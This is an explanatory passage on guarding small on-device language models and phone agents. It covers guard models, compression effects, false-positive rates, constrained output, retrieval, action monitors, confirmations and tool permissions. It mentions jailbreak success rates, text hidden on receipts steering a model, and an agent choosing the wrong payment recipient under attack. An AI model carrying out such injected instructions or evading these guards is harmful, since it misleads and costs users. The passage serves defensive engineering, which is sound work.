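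Some attacks target the guard. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes ways to make image guards flag safe inputs as unsafe, which could stop an app from serving ordinary users. Using a guard for a task it wasn't trained on is also risky. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found ready-made guards unreliable across different kinds of jailbreak tests.

A guard is itself a model, so compression can make it worse. MobileGrail blocked 72.8% of violations at 16 bits and 71.4% at 4 bits. Compression had a larger effect on a version that wrote longer explanations, raising the share of violations it allowed from 19% to 22%. Developers should therefore test the compressed guard as well as the compressed main model.

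When harmful requests are rare, a guard can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. SafeShield catches 88% of harmful requests and blocks 10.5% of harmless ones. If one request in 100 is harmful, a guard with these rates would block 88 harmful requests and about 1,040 harmless ones out of every 10,000 requests. People whose harmless requests are often refused are likely to turn the filter off or stop using the app.

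### Cheaper measures inside the app

A system message uses no memory beyond its own tokens. Some messages have nearly eliminated a problem, as Microsoft's did with guesses about a speaker's personal traits, but others did little or made things worse, so each message needs its own test. Microsoft also suggests limiting the number of turns in a conversation because its models can become inconsistent in long chats.

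Making a model use an image tool, a program that crops or marks up a picture, may make it harder to jailbreak. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, had models solve a harmless picture puzzle with such a tool and then gave them a harmful question with a different picture. The attack success rate fell by around 30% in relative terms, averaged across the models. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, it fell from 34.2% to 22.3% (69 to 45 of the 202 questions).

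Attacks still succeeded less often when the researchers replaced the tool's output with noise, but not when they kept only a text version of the earlier exchange, so using the tool seems to matter more than what it returns. They tested no model below 8 billion parameters, and more than a fifth of the attacks still worked on every model. The extra puzzle would also add several seconds on a phone.

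Narrowing the task removes many ways to misuse an app. The developer of an app that reads receipts can restrict the model's output to a date, a shop name and an amount by having the runtime give every token that would break the format a probability of zero. The date and amount fields then can't contain long harmful instructions, and the developer can limit the length of the shop name. The amount can still be wrong, though, and text hidden on the receipt could change it.

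Developers can also give a model the facts it needs. Zhou and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model scored 17% on questions about short passages when it answered from memory and 84% when the app supplied relevant passages. The test was easy, because the right passage was always among the first three search results, but about one answer in ten still wasn't faithful to the passage. Asking the same question several times and comparing the answers is a less useful check. Given one invented answer and one correct one, it would rank the invented answer as more suspect only 72% of the time, and generating each extra answer takes time and battery power.

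Guards that give a score instead of a verdict let an app treat doubtful cases separately. A developer could allow anything that scores below 0.2, block anything above 0.8 and send the rest to a person or a larger model. The HaloGuard paper suggests this arrangement, with the small guard on the device and a 4-billion-parameter one on a server for borderline requests. The user then loses privacy only for the requests the app sends on, and the app should ask before sending them. A phone without a connection has to refuse those requests or show the user a warning.

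### When the model can act

Agents need controls on actions as well as words, because an ordinary action such as pressing "Send" can be harmful if the recipient is wrong. MobileGrail therefore keeps notes of what the user authorised. In one of its examples, the agent reads the right phone number in a chat at step 2 but selects a different recipient at step 6, and the guard can block the transfer before the final confirmation at step 9. Zhang, Li and Chen tested the notes on 35 pairs of identical actions, one authorised and one not in each pair. The guard judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs with the notes and in 7 without them.

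Running the guard beside a 27-billion-parameter agent on 110 tasks containing attacks reduced completed attacks from 13 to 3. The agent also finished 58 tasks instead of 48, because the guard's feedback helped it return to the user's request. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, since an attack that the guard stops halfway still counts as partial.

User confirmation is a good backstop if the app asks rarely. In one set of MobileGrail's training data, most of it from attack scenarios, only 1,273 of 22,219 steps completed a violation. A user who had to approve every step would see about 16 harmless requests for each harmful one and would soon approve them without reading. It is better to ask only before steps that are hard to undo, such as paying, deleting, sending or sharing. The confirmation message should take the recipient and amount from the actual transaction, because a mistaken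 or manipulated model could describe them wrongly.

Limits on tools work even when both the model and the guard make mistakes. A receipt reader doesn't need access to contacts or the network. A photo organiser can have permission to move pictures to a folder the user can restore them from, but not to delete them. A payment agent can have a daily limit and a list of approved recipients. Ordinary program code has to enforce these rules, because a model may not follow rules written in its system message. The rules don't prevent a payment to the wrong approved recipient, so the user still needs to confirm payments. They also apply only to actions that go through the app, so hostile code in a downloaded model requires the isolation described earlier.

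### What built-in AI services add

Some phones and laptops come with a small model that apps can use. Nakka and colleagues mention Google's Gemini Nano, on Pixel phones since the Pixel 8 Pro, and Microsoft's Phi Silica, on Windows 11 Copilot+ PCs. Google runs Gemini Nano in an Android system service that filters both prompts and answers. Apple also checks prompts and answers for the model it offers to apps on recent iPhones, and an app gets an error when either fails the check.

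Built-in services also ease the memory problem, since several apps can share one copy of the model. The phone's maker can update the model and its filters for everyone. But developers have less control over the filter's threshold and can't keep an old version that worked better for their app.

A model that a user installs has only the filters that the user or the app's developer adds. The filters of a phone's built-in AI service don't cover it. *MOMAT* (2026) reports that most compressed models on edge devices run without dedicated safety mechanisms.
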